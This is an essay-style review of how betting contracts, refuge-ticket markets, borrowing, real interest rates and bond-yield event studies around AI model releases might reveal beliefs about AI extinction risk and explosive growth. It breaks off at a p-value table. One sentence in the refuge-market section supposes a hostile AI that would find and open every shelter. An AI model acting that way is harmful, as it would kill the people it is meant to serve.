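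Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024, which his opponent describes in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. The opponent, a donor to animal charities, gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe him €20,000 plus inflation. The donor put the risk of extinction at 1 in 10 million a year, so his decision depended almost entirely on whether he expected to be paid. At a 5% real return, his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised sum, and he expected 90%.

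Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay at about 50%. But he said his main motive was to show publicly that he was sincere, and he thought €10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Someone who valued early donations that highly might accept the same bet with a much lower probability of doom.

Repayment is harder to guarantee for larger bets. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and considered using his house as collateral, but he had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. Putting the repayment in escrow would protect the sceptic, but the believer would have to lock up more money than she receives, which defeats the purpose of paying her first.

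People stake far more when both sides can expect to collect if they win. In August 2026, three people put up $60,000 against $240,000 from two others in a *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The three win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They break even if the probability of that is 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%. The bet is some evidence of the participants' views on growth, but not of whether they expect to survive it.

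### Tickets to a refuge

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different solution in *Refuge Markets*. People would trade places in a shelter, which are most valuable during a disaster, instead of promises to pay after it. The shelter might be a converted mine with years of food and power, with some places for ordinary ticket holders for fixed periods. Tickets for each period would go on sale years ahead, and their prices should rise when buyers think a disaster in that period is more likely.

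Ticket prices would also rise when people get richer or interest rates change, so Hanson's *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection, such as a cheap hotel with the shelter dug underneath. His disaster indicator is the number of resort tickets it takes to buy one refuge ticket. He estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

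Suppose a week at the resort costs $500, and a buyer would pay for safety as if her life were worth $10 million. If she thinks disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking that week and the refuge would raise her chance of surviving it by 50 percentage points, access to the refuge is worth an extra 0.0001 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500, to her. A refuge ticket should then cost as much as two resort tickets.

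The ratio measures the chance of a disaster multiplied by how much the refuge would help. To estimate extinction risk from it, we have to assume that the disasters people can survive in a bunker rise and fall in likelihood with the ones they can't. This is plausible for pandemics, but much less so for AI. People like Yudkowsky worry most about a hostile AI that would find and open every shelter. That fear would not make a buyer pay more for a refuge, however likely she thought such an AI was, so the ratio would not reflect the danger.

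A reader objected that in a crisis, those in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replied that prices remain useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour the tickets. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a problem that no ticket design solves. People who overestimate the risk lose money steadily and eventually drop out, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster, so over time the market would tend to be left with the optimists.

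### Smaller disasters and later opinions

The same post suggests betting on near misses, such as biotechnology accidents or conventional wars involving nuclear powers. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive to collect, so the results correct both optimists and pessimists. A comparable contract for AI could cover a disaster that kills at least 100 people. Its price would measure the chance of that disaster, with the distortions that affect any market price.

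The further assumption concerns how often small disasters become large ones. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, uses a power law, under which the chance that a disaster's severity S exceeds some level s is

P(S > s) = k · s^(−α)

The larger α is, the rarer big disasters are compared with small ones. He cites an α of 0.41 for deaths in war and 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. If AI disasters followed the pattern of wars, about 1 in 1,700 disasters with at least 100 deaths would be severe enough to kill 8 billion people. If they followed the pattern of terrorism, the figure would be about 1 in 100 billion. Nobody knows which pattern is closer, or whether AI disasters follow a power law.

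Even with α fixed, the estimated chance of extinction depends on the shape of the curve as severity nears the size of the whole population. Hanson extends the curve for wars in two ways. If everyone dies once severity reaches the size of the population, the chance of human extinction is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If people differ a lot in their ability to survive, the chance is less than 1 in 3 million. Both versions fit the same record of smaller wars, so no contract on a small war could help choose between them.

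A smaller AI disaster might even reduce the risk of extinction. Some LEAP panellists expected an early disaster to frighten governments into acting. If they are right, a rising market price for a smaller disaster could indicate a lower risk of extinction.

Another kind of substitute is a bet on dramatic change in general. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, describes a bet in which Karnofsky, who has written widely about AI risk, wins $5,000 if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044, for better or worse. Because he wins in either case, the bet doesn't show how likely he thinks a good transformation is compared with a bad one. Investing the stakes makes the long wait less of an obstacle. In *Bets on an Extreme Future*, Hanson and his opponent bet on which type of AI will dominate, and the stake is whatever $3,000 in stock index funds is worth when the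 bet is settled.

A contract could also settle on what experts say later. For example, it might pay one cent for each percentage point in the median answer to ESPAI's general extinction question in 2030. If traders gave an 80% chance to a median of 10% and a 20% chance to a median of 20%, the contract would be worth 12 cents, ignoring interest. That price measures the median traders expect. It is a good estimate of the risk only if the researchers surveyed in 2030 are well informed and answer accurately. A trader who thinks those researchers will be far too optimistic should still bet on a low median.

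She would also have to study the survey's quirks. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump even when few of them have changed their minds. And the contract can never pay anyone for correctly expecting extinction before 2030.

Manifold has something similar for a single expert. Kendiukhov lists a market there on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year of the claim. A winner could collect, but if she agreed with Yudkowsky, she would think she probably had less than a year to use the money.

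### Conditional contracts

Governments would like to know whether a policy, such as a treaty to pause AI development, would make catastrophe less likely. In a conditional contract, traders bet on whether an outcome will occur if the treaty passes, and get their money back if it doesn't pass. A second contract covers the same outcome if the treaty fails, and the difference between the two prices is supposed to show the treaty's effect.

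However, the difference may reflect a common cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an invented example with seven equally likely futures, in which either Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush becomes US president and North Korea may attack with a nuclear weapon. In four futures, Kim Jong Un stays in power. Clinton and Bush each win two of these, and each faces an attack in one. In the other three, Kim falls and there is no attack. Clinton wins one and Bush wins two.

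An attack therefore occurs in one of Clinton's three victories and one of Bush's four, so accurate conditional prices would be 33 cents for Clinton and 25 cents for Bush. By construction, swapping the winner changes nothing in any of the seven futures, so the chance of an attack is 2/7, or about 29%, whichever candidate voters choose. The prices make Bush look safer only because Clinton wins more often in the futures where Kim survives.

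Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a real case from a play-money site in 2022. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and their prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could well make war more likely, but declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, which would raise the chance of a launch even if the zone itself had no effect.

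Market prices could easily make a useful AI treaty look dangerous in the same way. Governments are most likely to agree on a pause after a frightening accident, so traders might expect more AI disasters with a treaty than without one, even if the treaty prevents some of them.

Dynomight's most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random. The government could roll a 20-sided die, refund all bets if it lands on 1 to 19, and toss a coin to decide the policy if it lands on 20. The coin toss has no connection with accidents or aggressive leaders, so the prices would reflect the policy's effect. But no government is likely to leave an arms treaty to a coin toss, even one time in twenty. Traders also have to survive to collect, so they would have to bet on a smaller disaster, and we would have to assume that a policy that prevents smaller disasters also prevents extinction.

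A bet's conditions can also make it harder to interpret. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post reported giving Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of both happening is less than 1%. He might think that because he is sure such an AI would destroy the world, but someone who was sure that nobody will ever build one could accept the same bet.

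### Why don't believers borrow and spend?

Even if people who warn of doom rarely bet on it, their other financial decisions may reveal what they think. Caplan says he has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. According to *Betting on AI risk*, the economist Tyler Cowen has asked a similar question about financial markets, where believers could, for example, sell shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

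How much someone should borrow depends on how likely they think doom is and how soon they expect it. Ines, the hypothetical researcher, gives an extinction-level outcome a 5% chance by 2100, or about 0.07% a year if spread evenly over 74 years. She should be willing to pay roughly 0.07 percentage points more interest than someone who sees no risk, which would not noticeably change her borrowing. The argument therefore does not work against the typical ESPAI respondent, though it is stronger against someone like Colbourn, who gives doom a 50% chance by the end of 2027. That belief would justify borrowing at a real rate of about 20% a year.

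Colbourn tried to borrow, but he told readers that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, regardless of his assets. He had taken out a loan backed by cryptocurrency at about 10%, but he could lose more than the interest if the collateral fell in value. Credit limits like these are a good explanation for why people don't borrow large sums, but a weaker one for people with steady salaries and unused credit.

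Timing is the main difficulty with short selling. It pays only if share prices fall while markets still work and there is time to spend the profit. If AI companies prosper until shortly before a catastrophe, the short seller loses money until then, and her broker may close her position before she turns out to be right. *Betting on AI risk* replies that people who expect a catastrophe should also expect others to become alarmed eventually, and could buy options that profit from a crash. Someone who declines all such trades must think both that a catastrophe is coming and that share prices won't reflect the danger in time. Those beliefs are consistent if the danger arrives suddenly, and the essay concedes that people who can say neither how nor when it will arrive have very little to bet on. Many people who expect a catastrophe have bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which is a bet on AI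 becoming important rather than deadly.

People who believe AI may cause extinction may also have little use for extra money. A few years of luxury would be little consolation for losing their families, and someone who puts the risk at 50% sees an even chance of having to live with the debts afterwards. Those who think they can reduce the risk may want money now to fund that work, but a reputation for not repaying loans would make the work harder. Failing to borrow and spend heavily is therefore weak evidence that people doubt their stated beliefs, except perhaps for those who claim to be nearly certain of extinction within a few years and can borrow cheaply.

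Heavy borrowing would be ambiguous too. A reader of the essay pointed out that people should borrow and spend now whether they expect AI to kill everyone or to make everyone fabulously rich. Even if Caplan met a heavily indebted believer in powerful AI, he could not tell from the debts alone which future that person expected.

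## What do interest rates imply about expected growth and catastrophe?

One person who expects doom may be unable to borrow much from a bank, but if millions of savers came to expect either extinction or enormous wealth, interest rates would have to change for everybody. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based an argument on this effect in an essay they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023.

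Real interest rates should rise if people expect either human extinction or very rapid economic growth. If people learned that humanity would probably die out next year, they would see little point in saving, so there would be less money to lend, and borrowers would have to offer higher real rates to get any. If they learned instead that everyone would be ten times richer next year, an extra dollar would be worth more to them today, while they are comparatively poor, so they would also save less and try to borrow more. If people expected either outcome in the 2040s, that should raise real yields on bonds that pay out after the 2040s.

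At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues thought this meant that either transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years, or financial markets were badly wrong. They estimated that if the markets were wrong, investors were overlooking at least $1 trillion in the US Treasury bond market alone.

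They expanded the essay into a paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), and have revised it since. The July 2026 update of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) summarizes a version from June 2026. That version keeps the central argument but also covers an opposing effect, which is that people who are unsure about their future may save more as a precaution.

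### The formula

A standard way to write the relationship, including the effect of uncertainty, is

r = ρ + δ + γg − γ²σ²/2

where r is the real interest rate per year. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- ρ is impatience, or how strongly people prefer spending now to spending the same amount a year later.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Each percentage point of risk adds about one point to the rate.
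- g is the mean growth of log consumption, which for ordinary growth rates is close to the percentage by which people expect their spending to rise each year.
- γ is risk aversion, which determines how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her. If γ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.
- σ² is the variance of log consumption growth, a measure of how unsure people are about it.

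The formula follows from what a saver would pay today for one unit of consumption next year. Her discount factor, the value she puts on that unit today, is e^(−ρ) · (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) if humanity survives and zero if it dies out, where C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next. The price of a safe bond is the average discount factor over all the futures she considers possible. Humanity survives the year with a probability of about e^(−δ), and if log consumption growth is normally distributed, (C₁/C₀)^(−γ) averages e^(−γg + γ²σ²/2). Multiplying these two terms by e^(−ρ) gives the bond's price. A bond with yield r costs e^(−r), so setting the exponents equal gives the formula.

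Uncertainty lowers the rate because savers care most about the futures in which they are poor. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to a saver if her consumption doubles and four times as much if it halves. If both are equally likely, the dollar is worth 2.125 times as much on average as it would be with unchanged consumption, so she has more reason to save.

For the same reason, a catastrophe that leaves survivors can have the opposite effect from extinction. Chow and colleagues point out that economists generally expect the risk of such disasters to lower real rates, because savings would be especially valuable afterwards. A higher probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity (LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe) might therefore reduce interest rates, while a higher probability that it kills everyone should increase them. Permanent disempowerment, which ESPAI counts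 as equally bad, could raise or lower rates, depending on whether people could still collect on their bonds and spend the money.

### How large a belief has to be

Suppose investors expect no extinction risk for ten years and a 1% risk every year after that. A 30-year bond is exposed to the risk for 20 years, so the chance that anyone is alive to collect the payment is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Investors will pay 18% less for the bond, which adds about 0.67 percentage points to its annual yield (1 point for each of 20 years, averaged over 30). The yield on a 10-year bond doesn't change, so comparing bonds of different lengths can show when investors expect the risk to begin.

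Most surveyed researchers' beliefs would raise interest rates much less. ESPAI's 2023 median of 5% within 100 years amounts to about 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which would add 0.05 points to the interest rate. The Summit attendees' median of 25% by 2100, which covers all causes, would add about 0.4 points. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add nearly 7 points to a 10-year rate, which would be obvious. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that savers as a group don't expect extinction soon, but they are consistent with everyone sharing the median ESPAI respondent's view.

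At first, expected growth seems to have a larger effect on interest rates than expected catastrophe. In an example from Chow and colleagues with impatience of 1% and γ = 1, ordinary growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, a common benchmark for the growth AI might cause, implies a real rate of 31%. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

The example assumes that people are certain of the growth rate, and this assumption matters a lot. Suppose savers instead think growth is equally likely to be 30% a year from now on or to stay at 2%. Average growth is 16%, but the 30-year rate would be about 5.3%, compared with 17% if 16% growth were certain. With 30% growth, people would be thousands of times richer when a 30-year bond pays out, so the payment would be almost worthless to them. The bond is therefore worth about half of what it would be if growth were sure to stay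 at 2%, which adds only 2.3 percentage points to its annual yield. With a 10% chance of 30% growth, the 30-year rate would rise by about 0.35 points and the 10-year rate by about one point.

Chow and colleagues did allow for uncertainty in a separate calculation, which used forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated when computing power would suffice for transformative AI. Her median date was 2050 when she published in 2020, and she moved it to 2040 two years later. They found that her probabilities implied substantially higher rates than those in the market, and that the market was decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. The example above suggests a limit on how much higher the implied rates could be, since a 50% chance of transformative AI within 30 years would add at most 2.3 points to a 30-year rate, even if bond payments became worthless as soon as it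 arrived.

### Hope and fear in a single number

Four groups of savers with different beliefs illustrate how little we can infer about the causes of an interest rate from the rate alone. All four groups have γ = 1 and impatience of 1%, and the figures are for a 30-year bond.

| Belief | Extinction risk per year | Average growth | Effect of uncertainty | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes little | 0% | 2% | 0 | 3% |
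| AI makes people richer | 0% | 3% | 0 | 4% |
| AI may kill everyone | 1% | 2% | 0 | 4% |
| AI may make people much richer, but nobody knows by how much | 0% | 6% | −3 points | 4% |

The last row assumes that people are unsure about the permanent growth rate, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi show that this uncertainty matters more for longer bonds, because an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Their version of the formula multiplies the uncertainty term by the number of years, so the term can cancel out a large rise in expected growth.

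An economist who sees the interest rate rise from 3% to 4% can't tell which of the last three beliefs caused it. Even in principle, they can't use the price of a safe bond to separate fear of extinction from hope of extreme abundance. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a bond payment is worthless both after extinction and when abundance means nobody needs money, so the two prospects have the same effect on the price.

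Chow and colleagues doubt that share prices can show whether investors expect growth or catastrophe. Fear of extinction lowers share prices, but expected growth can raise or lower them, because it increases both future profits and the interest rate investors use to discount those profits. Which effect is larger depends on how willing people are to shift their spending between years, and economists would have to assume a value for that willingness before they could infer anything about AI from share prices.

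### Evidence that growth and danger affect saving

The formula is useful only if real interest rates respond to expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues tested this with inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are real rates because their payments rise with consumer prices. They compared yields in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada with each country's growth over the following 10 years, and also over 15 and 20 years for the first two. Higher real rates tended to precede higher growth. If the pattern holds, the US 10-year rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 predicts average growth of 2.6% over the next decade, which is too low to include a growth explosion.

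Chow and colleagues call this taking the data "far too seriously". The charts contain many points, but yields from 2005 and 2006 are compared with nearly the same decade of growth. The US series runs from 1999 to 2022, so it contains only two decades that don't overlap, and the four countries together have about ten such decades. Growth in these countries also moves together, and both growth and interest rates may have followed long trends for unrelated reasons.

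In the November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues tried to deal with this by checking whether real rates change when professional forecasters change their long-term growth forecasts, and whether they respond to waves of patenting that should raise expected growth. They also used surveys of expected inflation from 89 countries over 30 years to calculate real rates from ordinary bonds. In all these tests, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. According to Andrews and Farboodi, earlier studies found a modest or negative relationship, but those studies used shorter-term rates, other measures of inflation, or both. The new evidence seems good enough to support the claim that growth expectations matter for long-term rates. But it comes from economies growing at ordinary speeds, and nobody has observed how interest rates behave when people expect growth of 30% a year.

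There is much less evidence about catastrophe. Chow and colleagues searched the literature and found essentially nothing on how existential risk affects real rates, so they rely mostly on studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy became available nearby. In another experiment there, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in farming and livestock after researchers corrected them. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

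These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. They could understate the effect of extinction, since someone who expects only her own death may still save for her children. They could also overstate it, because a diagnosis is far more convincing than a stranger's forecast about AI. The closest parallel is the Cold War. People who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less, according to a small set of papers that Chow and colleagues consider severely limited. Those people may also have been more pessimistic in general, and saved less for that reason.

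### What else moves long-term yields

Long-term yields have risen in 2026. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds reached its highest level since 2007 in May, and in September MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) still described long-term yields as reaching multiyear highs. These are nominal yields, which include expected inflation. If expected inflation were 2.5%, a nominal yield of 5% would mean a real yield of about 2.5%, or 0.9 points more than at the end of 2022. With γ = 1, that increase could reflect 0.9 points of extra expected growth, an extinction risk of 0.9% a year, or factors unrelated to AI.

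Other influences on interest rates are at least this large. Rachel (2025) estimates in *What next for r∗?* that changes in the supply of capital, and to a lesser extent in the demand for it, lowered the natural rate of interest in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. (The natural rate is the real rate that central banks use as a policy benchmark.) Chow and colleagues mention several trends that affect rates, including slower population growth, ageing and longer retirements, but argue that growth of 30% a year would outweigh them all. That is true if people are nearly certain such growth is coming. But a 10% chance of it adds only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year rate, which would be easy to miss in a 5-point decline.

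Central banks also affect long-term bond yields. Between 27 February and 27 May 2026, 10-year Treasury yields rose by 51 basis points (0.51 percentage points). *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* (2026), by the bond manager PIMCO, attributes 38 of these basis points to changes in investors' expectations about short-term rates, which central banks largely control. It attributes the other 13 to the term premium, the extra return investors demand for tying up money for a long time.

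AI companies now push up interest rates by borrowing, as governments do. According to Reuters, technology companies including Meta and Oracle had raised $250 billion in debt markets worldwide by early June, and analysts partly blamed AI investment for the rise in Treasury yields in May. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) describes how data-centre projects add to the supply of long-term debt that investors have to absorb. MSCI expects the effect on Treasury yields to be limited, since investors increasingly treat the companies' bonds as riskier than government debt and therefore as less of a substitute. To the extent that the effect exists, borrowers' optimism about AI is enough to raise interest rates, even if lenders don't share it.

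### Why Maresca's two models disagree

Chow and colleagues' basic argument assumes that AI affects everyone in the same way. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, dropped this assumption in two papers and got opposite results.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that AI will replace all human labour when it arrives, and that richer households will end up controlling more of the AI workers. A household's share depends on its capital k compared with average capital K:

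share = (k/K)^λ / average of (k/K)^λ over all households

If λ = 0, every household gets the same number of AI workers, and the model reduces to Chow and colleagues' growth scenario. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI workers.

With λ = 1, capital bought today earns the ordinary return and also gives its owner a larger claim on AI labour later. Bonds give no such claim, so they have to pay much more interest to attract buyers. Maresca took the probable arrival dates from Cotra's and Metaculus's forecasts and assumed that productivity grows by 30% a year after arrival. Under these assumptions, the one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition for AI labour.

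The rate rises here for a different reason than in Chow and colleagues' argument, where people save less. Maresca's households save more to get ahead of one another, but none gains an advantage because they all do it. Savings data could therefore help distinguish the two mechanisms. Actual interest rates are far below 10%, but this doesn't refute the model, because it assumes that all households believe the forecasts. Maresca acknowledges that the average household probably expects life to go on much as before.

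In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, the risk-free rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity. The equity premium, the extra return people expect from shares over safe assets, rises from 6% to over 20%.

The main difference is who benefits. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation of the 2026 model, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose decisions set the price of safe bonds may own few of these assets and may depend on wages that AI threatens, so their consumption can fall while the economy booms. For example, a worker with γ = 1 and impatience of 1% might expect her consumption to shrink by 1% a year. The formula implies that she will buy a safe bond at a real rate of 1% − 1%, or zero, even though the average person's consumption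 is growing by 11%.

Chow and colleagues had considered inequality in 2023 and thought it would only dampen the effect. They argued that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted by wealth, so if a small elite expected to become extremely rich, their wish to borrow and spend early would dominate. The disagreement is therefore about whether the future winners would borrow enough from everyone else to push the rate up. They might not, since their expected gains are very risky and lenders may not accept them as collateral. Chow and colleagues also argued that growth of 30% a year would be impossible without benefits across the whole economy. It is more plausible that some people would lose out if growth were 11%, as in Maresca's second paper.

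The newsletter Blockworks quotes the judgement that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If so, a low interest rate is poor evidence against expectations of rapid growth. It is better evidence against widespread fear of extinction, which would hit workers and shareholders alike, but other effects can offset the effect of that fear on interest rates. If the worker in the example also saw a 1% yearly risk of extinction, she would require a real rate of 1%, far below the 3% she would require if she expected ordinary growth and had no fear of extinction.

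### New goods, rich savers and safer government debt

A different objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not a single thing. If AI only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them in the future. But AI might also create new things worth saving for. Someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has good reason to want more money then, however rich she is. Andrews and Farboodi note that an appendix to the latest version of Chow and colleagues' paper acknowledges this. The appendix lists models with a growing variety of goods among those in which higher expected growth can leave real rates flat or lower them. The same can happen in models where people are short-sighted or judge their consumption against what they are used to.

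Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, considers what happens if AI shifts income towards owners of capital, who save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Andrews and Farboodi use this to explain how good news about AI could lower interest rates, since the extra savings have to be invested. Caballero's current abstract describes a less direct path, in which optimism during the boom increases the demand for investment and *raises* the real rate, as owners put off consumption to pay for new equipment. The rate is lower only once the economy has settled into a lasting state with more capital. Rates could therefore rise in one decade and fall in the next while belief in AI stays the same.

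Treasury bonds may also be riskier than the formula assumes. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that Treasury investors are implicitly betting on productivity growth. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government collects more tax and can repay its debts more easily. Investors then demand less compensation for risk, so good news about AI can lower yields. An economist who treated yields purely as a measure of expected growth would wrongly conclude that investors expected slower growth.

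The mechanism is plausible, but Andrews and Farboodi found little support for it in the price of insurance against a US government default. If investors thought AI was making the government more solvent, this insurance should get cheaper on good news about AI, but the paper found no strong pattern of this kind. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* nevertheless includes improved public finances among its reasons why AI may lower rates.

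### What technology firms' spending implies

Bond yields reflect what lenders expect, whereas *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) looks at the companies building the data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are on course to spend about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027, although none of the companies has published guidance for that year.

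In this model, a firm invests until the expected return from more equipment equals its cost, including depreciation and the return investors require. The amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity. The surge in investment makes sense if firms expect productivity in the AI sector to be about 2.7 times as high as before. That increase alone would add 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

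Industry forecasts suggest that the firms are considering further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter model these as a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years, then a chance of about 4% a year, which they derive from share prices. In their model, AI adds 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, depending on how many jumps occur. Long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but outcomes vary widely.

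Their risk-free rate still rises by only about half a percentage point. If growth would otherwise have been 2%, an increase to 7% should add about 5 points to the rate in their model, so uncertainty around the boom must cancel out roughly nine-tenths of the effect. Yields on 10-year Treasuries rose by about half a point between late February and late May 2026. An economist watching bond yields might therefore not notice if investors had very high expectations for AI.

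Wachter and Wachter infer the 7% from spending by assuming that firms invest to maximize their value. It should not be read as what technology executives believe, because a firm may also spend for fear of falling behind a rival, as the RAND review pointed out. The long-run part of the estimate depends on share prices, which may be too high. The method also can't measure fear of extinction. Such fear would affect investment by raising the return that investors require, but Wachter and Wachter take that return as given and assume it stays constant, so it drops out of their calculation.

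### Have bond investors studied AI risk at all?

Bond investors do study AI. PIMCO, for example, has published analyses of how it affects interest rates and the supply of debt. But the reasons PIMCO gives for why AI might lower rates are precautionary saving, demand for safe assets and better public finances, all of which matter in futures where people survive and governments pay their debts. Interest rates may not fully reflect even expectations of growth. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March, Halperin, who co-wrote the original argument, discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in rates.

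Chow and colleagues start from the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information because anyone who knows better can profit by trading. A few well-informed traders with enough money can correct the price, even if other investors don't understand AI. For example, a trader who foresees an economic boom that others have missed can bet on higher long-term interest rates and profit when growth picks up and rates rise.

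The same reasoning is much weaker for extinction, because a trader who foresees it may never collect the profit and so has little reason to correct a price that doesn't reflect it. Real rates could still rise without such traders if ordinary savers became worried enough to spend their money instead. But much saving happens through pension contributions that people rarely adjust, and insurers and pension funds buy long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever their managers think about AI. A low real rate may therefore mean either that investors think extinction is unlikely or that they have never considered it.

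## Why do bond yields move when new AI models are released?

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how rates *change* when investors learn something new about AI. If bond investors have never thought about AI, a powerful new model should have no effect on the yield of a 20-year government bond.

### Comparing prices around the news

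Economists call this method an event study. They list dates on which relevant news arrived, measure how much a price changed around each one, and average the changes. A single date is weak evidence because other news can move the price at the same time. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Averaging should mostly cancel out the effects of other news, unless that news tends to push yields in the same direction whenever a model comes out.

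Suppose unrelated news typically moves a yield by 30 basis points, up or down, over the weeks around a release. The average move over 30 separate releases would then typically differ from the true effect by 30/√30, or about 5.5 basis points. A true effect of 10 basis points would be a third as large as the noise around one release, but nearly twice as large as the noise in the average.

An event study can show a change in investors' beliefs but not the level of those beliefs. The yield should fall by about 0.1 percentage points whether investors lower their estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% or from 0.1% to zero. A release also moves yields only if it surprises investors. If they had expected GPT-5 to be exactly as good as it was, its release would not have moved yields, however strongly they believed that AI would transform the economy.

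### Thirty releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates from November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models were most consistently near the top of the public ranking LM Arena. They tracked yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it.

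On average, yields on US Treasury bonds fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

A lower yield means a higher price, because the buyer pays more for the same future payments. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, an article on an earlier version of the paper, wrongly reports that bond prices fell. It also quotes Andrews, who had thought growth expectations might rise around releases and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising".

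The releases came so close together that their windows overlap. Friday 14 November 2025, for example, was two trading days after GPT-5.1, one before Grok 4.1 and two before Gemini 3 Pro. Andrews and Farboodi deal with this through a regression that treats each day's change in yield as a sum:

change on 14 November = α₂ + α₋₁ + α₋₂ + … + other news

Here α₂ is the typical change two days after a release, α₋₁ is the typical change one day before, and so on. The equation for a given day has one term for every release whose window includes that day. The sum of the α's over the whole window is the total effect of a typical release.

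### Could it be chance?

Andrews and Farboodi checked this in two ways. One was a permutation test, in which they replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the number in each year the same, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. If random dates rarely produce a change as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. A p-value of 0.04 means that chance would produce a result at least this extreme about 4% of the time.

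The permutation test assumes that companies' release dates are as good as random within each year. This would be wrong if, for example, one company's release prompted its rivals to hurry. The time-shift test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This avoids the first test's assumption, but it assumes instead that yields fluctuate in the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out the eight dates after 7 July 2025.

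With many bonds and maturities to test, some results would look significant by luck. The p-values below include a correction for this.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each way | Permutation, 30 days each way | Time shift, 15 days each way | Time shift, 30 days each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
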